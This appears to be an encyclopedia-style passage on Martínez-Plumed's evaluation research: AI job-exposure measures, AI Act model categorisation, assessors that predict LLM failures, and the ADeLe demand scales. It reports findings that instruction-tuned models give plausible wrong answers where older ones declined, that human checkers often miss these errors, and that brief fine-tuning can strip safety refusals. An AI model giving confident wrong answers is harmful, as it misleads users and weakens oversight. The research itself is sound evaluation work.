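Martínez-Plumed co-wrote "Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI" (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021) with first author Tolan, Annarosa Pesole, Fernández-Macías, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez. The article connects jobs to AI research by linking work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to AI benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues later built their capability scales on the same 14 abilities.

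The method uses the abilities to connect jobs to benchmarks, because few benchmarks resemble a whole job. An insurance clerk, for example, may have to read a complaint and decide whether the company should pay. There may be no benchmark for handling complaints, but many test the ability to understand text. If researchers are working intensively on those benchmarks, the method rates the clerk's task as more exposed to AI. An occupation's exposure depends on the tasks it involves and on how much AI research addresses the abilities those tasks require.

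The weak point is using research activity as a proxy for progress. Researchers lose interest in a benchmark once systems have solved it, so activity may fall just when AI has mastered the ability. Researchers can also publish hundreds of papers on a very hard benchmark with little improvement. Even real progress on a benchmark does not guarantee a usable product, as the readiness studies show. A high score therefore means researchers are working on abilities that matter in an occupation. A government cannot use it to predict how many jobs will disappear, and AI may instead help people in that occupation do their work.

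A related study, "Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks", looked at the researchers who compete on benchmarks. Martínez-Plumed, Pablo Barredo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hernández-Orallo published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. According to AI Watch, benchmarks have created competition and collaboration that are poorly understood, and the paper provides a method for analysing how the different entrants behave and react. The study is also relevant to the jobs study, because the amount of research on a benchmark depends partly on who chooses to compete on it.

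### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, so regulators need to decide which models belong in that category. They also need a rule for when a modified model legally counts as a new one, such as after a company trains an existing model further on its own data.

Martínez-Plumed, John Burden, Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo addressed both problems in two 2025 JRC reports, which Gómez and David Fernández-Llorca edited. "A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation" deals with the category itself. The other report, according to its title, proposes a way to classify modified models as new "based on behavioural changes". The six also wrote a paper on categorisation under the Act for a December 2025 workshop in San Diego.

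Testing a model's behaviour has an advantage over measuring how much extra training it received, because a short period of training can make a model drop its safety refusals, while a much longer one may barely change what it does. Choosing what to test is difficult, however, because two models may behave identically on one benchmark and very differently on another. The result therefore depends on which tasks the regulator includes and how large a difference it accepts.

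## Predicting when language models fail

Comparing how two models behave on a set of tasks doesn't show whether either will answer the next question correctly. Martínez-Plumed and his co-authors have worked on this problem since 2022 using assessors, which are separate models that learn from a system's past successes and failures to estimate the probability that it will answer a new question correctly. If the probability is low, the user can send the question to another system or to a person.

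### Assessors and PredictaBoard

Hernández-Orallo, Wout Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed set out the idea in "Training on the Test Set", a 2022 conference paper. Researchers normally use a system's test results only to calculate its score. In this approach, they also use the results to train the assessor to find patterns in the instances the system got wrong. The assessor can make its prediction before the system runs on a new instance, so the user doesn't pay for an answer that will probably be wrong.

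In a second 2022 paper, "Reject Before You Run", Lexin Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and three colleagues used small language models as assessors for large ones. According to *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), this almost halved both errors and computation on certain tasks. The obvious alternative, asking a model how confident it is, requires running the model first, and training on human feedback tends to make its confidence a less reliable guide.

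PredictaBoard, which Martínez-Plumed co-wrote, is a benchmark for assessors. It scores each assessor together with the language model it predicts, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless. The assessor ranks questions by predicted success without seeing the model's answers, and the benchmark measures the share of questions the user could accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this share the predictably valid region.

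Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. An assessor ranks the answers from most to least likely to be right, and the wrong ones are in sixth, eighth and tenth place. A user who tolerates 20% errors can accept the first seven answers, which include one mistake (14%). Accepting an eighth would raise the error rate to 25%. A user who tolerates only 10% has to stop after five. If a better assessor ranked all three mistakes last, the first user could accept eight answers and the second could accept seven.

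The researchers paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, making 492 pairs. They trained the assessors on results from MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, and the assessors used only the text of each question. To judge the assessors separately from the models, the researchers used measures such as AUROC, the probability that an assessor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Most assessors did about as well as chance, and only a few pairs had an AUROC near 0.7.

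The predictably valid region was fairly large for the best pairs at a 20% error limit, but it shrank drastically at 10% and was close to zero at limits stricter than 5%. Results were worse on a second benchmark that the assessors had not trained on. The assessors were deliberately basic, so the experiment shows how much room there was for improvement rather than the best possible performance.

### The 2024 *Nature* paper

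People also predict when a model will fail, usually by judging how hard the question looks. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this works. Martínez-Plumed is the third of its six authors. The team tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

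The five benchmarks covered addition, anagrams, the geography of cities, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers asked every question in 15 phrasings and collected about 4.2 million responses, which they sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant. A response was avoidant if the model refused, changed the subject or otherwise did not answer.

They also ran two studies with paid volunteers. In the first, people judged how hard the questions were. These judgments gave each question a difficulty from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of people expected to fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35, and a 16-letter anagram scored 97. In the second, people judged whether a model's answers were correct.

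The newer models were right more often, and success fell as difficulty rose, as people would expect, but the models still made mistakes on easy questions. A person who had seen a model add 50-digit numbers might trust it to add 3,913 and 92, and get a wrong answer. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct answers even at the lowest difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty and showed no clear gain on easy ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

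The instruction-following models avoided questions far less often, and GPT-4 almost never did. Plausible wrong answers replaced much of this avoidance. The models also did not decline more often as questions got harder, which would have warned users. The researchers could separate the effect of the extra training from that of size because BLOOM and LLaMA include nine pairs of models that differ only in that training. In these pairs, too, the versions with the extra training avoided less and made more errors.

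Human checking did not make up for this, because the volunteers often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognise as hard. The model's and the checkers' error rates were both low only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. Zhou and colleagues concluded that relying on human oversight is hazardous where the truth is critical.

A model can be called "unreliable" even as it becomes more accurate. Suppose an old model gives 20 correct, 50 avoidant and 30 incorrect answers out of 100, and a new one gives 60, 5 and 35. The new model is right three times as often, but when it isn't right, it gives a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of 38%. Whether that is worse depends on how much harm a mistake does. Much of the raw models' avoidance was text that could not be read as an answer, so less avoidance did not always mean less caution. Trained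 models admitted more often that they didn't know, though not consistently.

Most of the volunteers were not experts, and a chemist would presumably catch more mistakes in a chemistry answer than they did. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They also didn't know how often people use each of the 15 phrasings in practice, and they left out models that use external tools or elaborate reasoning.

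Those exclusions now cover most of the models people use, so the 2024 figures are out of date. The evidence on somewhat newer models is indirect. Of the questions GPT-4o got wrong, Pacchiardi and colleagues looked at the five that an assessor had been most confident it would get right. They were short, and many seemed straightforward. In results that Zhou and colleagues published in 2026, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 89% to 99% on five benchmarks with uniformly low demands. Errors on easy questions had become rarer but still occurred. Neither test measured avoidance or whether people notice mistakes.

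### Rating what each question demands

The 2024 study used a different measure of difficulty for each benchmark, such as the number of letters in an anagram. The 2026 *Nature* paper on general scales replaces these with a single set of scales for all tasks. The method is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". The paper has 26 authors, with Lexin Zhou, Xing Xie of Microsoft Research Asia and Hernández-Orallo as corresponding authors. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes the study as led by the University of Cambridge.

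ADeLe has 18 rubrics, or written scoring guides. Eleven describe general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and the team developed these eleven from the 14 abilities in the earlier jobs study. Five describe areas of knowledge. Another covers how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised a familiar one. The last covers how much material a question contains, because ten easy sums in one question are harder to get entirely right than one sum, though they need no more mathematical ability. A separate score from 0 to 100 records how hard the answer is to guess.

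Each rubric gives a demand level from 0 to 5 or more, with three examples for each level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can answer a question at level 3, and the share falls tenfold with each level, to one in 10,000 at level 5. The researchers have not yet calibrated the scales against real people, and one of their examples suggests that they need to. They say that the Sally–Anne test, in which a child must realise that Sally doesn't know her marble has been moved, may be level 4 for understanding other minds. Most schoolchildren pass this test, although the rule of thumb implies that only about one person in 1,000 should.

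The team gathered questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, mostly published in 2024, and had GPT-4o rate them. After removing questions with doubtful answers or unclear grading, they were left with 16,108 and nearly 290,000 ratings.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five authors, not including Martínez-Plumed, rated 900 instances by hand, with three people rating each one. Agreement was measured by comparing the spread of the ratings with the spread of random ones. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and researchers generally regard anything above 0.7 as good. The five averaged 0.83 among themselves. They then settled their larger disagreements by discussion, and GPT-4o's agreement with the result averaged 0.86. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applied the rubrics as their designers intended, but weaker evidence that other people would read them the same way, because all five raters worked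 on the project.

### From ratings to ability profiles

The researchers then tested 15 language models on all the instances. For each model and scale, they plotted a characteristic curve showing the success rate at each demand level. They counted an instance at level 3 for logical reasoning, for example, only if none of its other demands was above 3, because otherwise the model might have failed for lack of knowledge. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, and its 18 abilities form its ability profile.

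Unlike an average score, a model's ability does not depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the relevant natural science questions correctly, which gave it an ability of 4.3. If the researchers had repeated the hardest questions hundreds of times, its average would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. A model's ability also does not depend on the other models in the study, as an estimate from item response theory would.

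The profiles help explain why one model can do so differently on tests that all claim to measure reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. Zhou and colleagues compared these with the demands of four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Correct answers | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
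| GSM8K | 90.5% | Typically level 2 for quantitative, 1 for logical and 0 for inductive reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard, but similar in other respects |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Around level 4, and sometimes 5, on some scales |

GSM8K's demands are far below the model's abilities, so the high score is unsurprising. OlymMATH Hard's demands are close to the model's limits or above them. If the model's quantitative ability fell to 3, it would still do nearly as well on GSM8K, but if that ability fell to 1, its GSM8K score would be much lower.

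The comparison explains the direction of the gap better than its size. An ability of 4.5 means the model should pass more than half of questions at level 4, yet it passed only 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard. One likely reason is that these questions make several high demands at once. If a question makes three independent demands and the model has a 50% chance of meeting each, it will meet all three only 12.5% of the time. Real demands overlap, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why considering one scale at a time can make predictions too optimistic.

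The ratings also showed that no benchmark measured all of what it was meant to measure and only that. MedCalcBench, for instance, is meant to test medical calculation, but its questions varied mainly in how much searching through text they required. Among the models, size mattered most for knowledge. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 did better in logic and mathematics, as expected, and also in understanding other people's minds. That last result is less certain, because only about 300 instances in the battery tested that ability.

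### The "90% accuracy" statement

When the paper appeared, Martínez-Plumed said in UPV's press release that the team could predict "with around 90% accuracy" whether a model would solve a new task. The release doesn't specify the kind of accuracy. Microsoft's article on the same research, *ADeLe*, gives a figure of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B.

The *Nature* paper measures prediction by AUROC and reports 0.882 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues report 0.870 for Llama-3.1-405B in the 2025 preprint. The statement therefore probably gives a rounded-up AUROC as a percentage, in which case "accuracy" is the wrong word. An AUROC of 0.88 means that, given one question GPT-4o got right and one it got wrong, the assessor would rank them correctly 88% of the time, not that 88% of the assessor's yes-or-no predictions are correct.

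Accuracy would be a poor measure of these predictions. Babbage-002, the weakest model in the study, solved only 10.2% of the instances, so someone who knew nothing about the questions could always predict failure and be right 89.8% of the time. Their AUROC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

A second problem is the word "new". The 0.88 comes from tests in which the assessor had trained on other questions from the same tasks. The researchers also ran two harder tests, in which they withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks from training. They compared their assessor, which uses only the demand ratings and the guessing score, with two that work from the text of the question. One of these averages numerical representations of the words, and the other is a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, with extra training for the job. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 models, with more weight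 for the more accurate ones:

| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word averages | Trained LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks absent from training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks absent from training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

For tasks the assessor has not seen, the average is 0.81 rather than 0.9. The figure is higher for GPT-4o, at 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. The drop is steepest for reasoning models, with o1 falling from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. This matters because most leading models now reason before they answer. The researchers attribute the drop to too few very hard questions and too little variety in the training data.

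Even so, the assessor that uses demand ratings clearly does best on unfamiliar benchmarks. Its predicted success rates there differed from the actual rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the other two assessors. On familiar tasks the trained LLaMA does just as well, but training it takes about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the demand-based assessor trains in about four seconds once GPT-4o has rated the questions. A company could use such predictions to estimate how often a model will fail at a new job, but would be unwise to rely on them for any single important answer.

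### Limits and extensions

ADeLe depends heavily on GPT-4o, which rated the demands, helped to grade the answers and was one of the 15 models under test. The researchers discarded about 12% of the instances because GPT-4o and a second grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's own answer was right. This may partly explain why GPT-4o looks like the most predictable model, since only its results were cleaned this way. The ratings don't seem to require GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, agreed with the human raters almost as well (0.83) and gave similarly good predictions. A much smaller LLaMA model scored 0.74, and its predictions were moderately worse.

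The 18 scales also overlap. Most correlations between them are low or moderate, but the scale for learning and abstraction has a correlation above 0.8 with both logical reasoning and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). When a model fails a question that scores high on all three, the profile can't show which ability was missing. The overlap affects predictions less. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success about as well as all 18, which suggests that the full set is more useful for explaining failures than for forecasting them.

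The tests covered only English text and included little that required a model to act over many steps. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a review of the preprint, gives the example of systems that handle advanced mathematics but struggle to play Pokémon. ADeLe may eventually help explain such cases, but its current rubrics don't fully cover skills such as navigation.

The newest models in the study date from the winter of 2024–25, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. The best models in the study already had some abilities above 5, the top of the scale, so the researchers could estimate those abilities only by extending the curves. They propose a second rubric for questions at level 5 and above, so that old ratings would remain valid. Martínez-Plumed helped extend the approach from capabilities to propensities in the 2026 paper with Romero-Alvarado.
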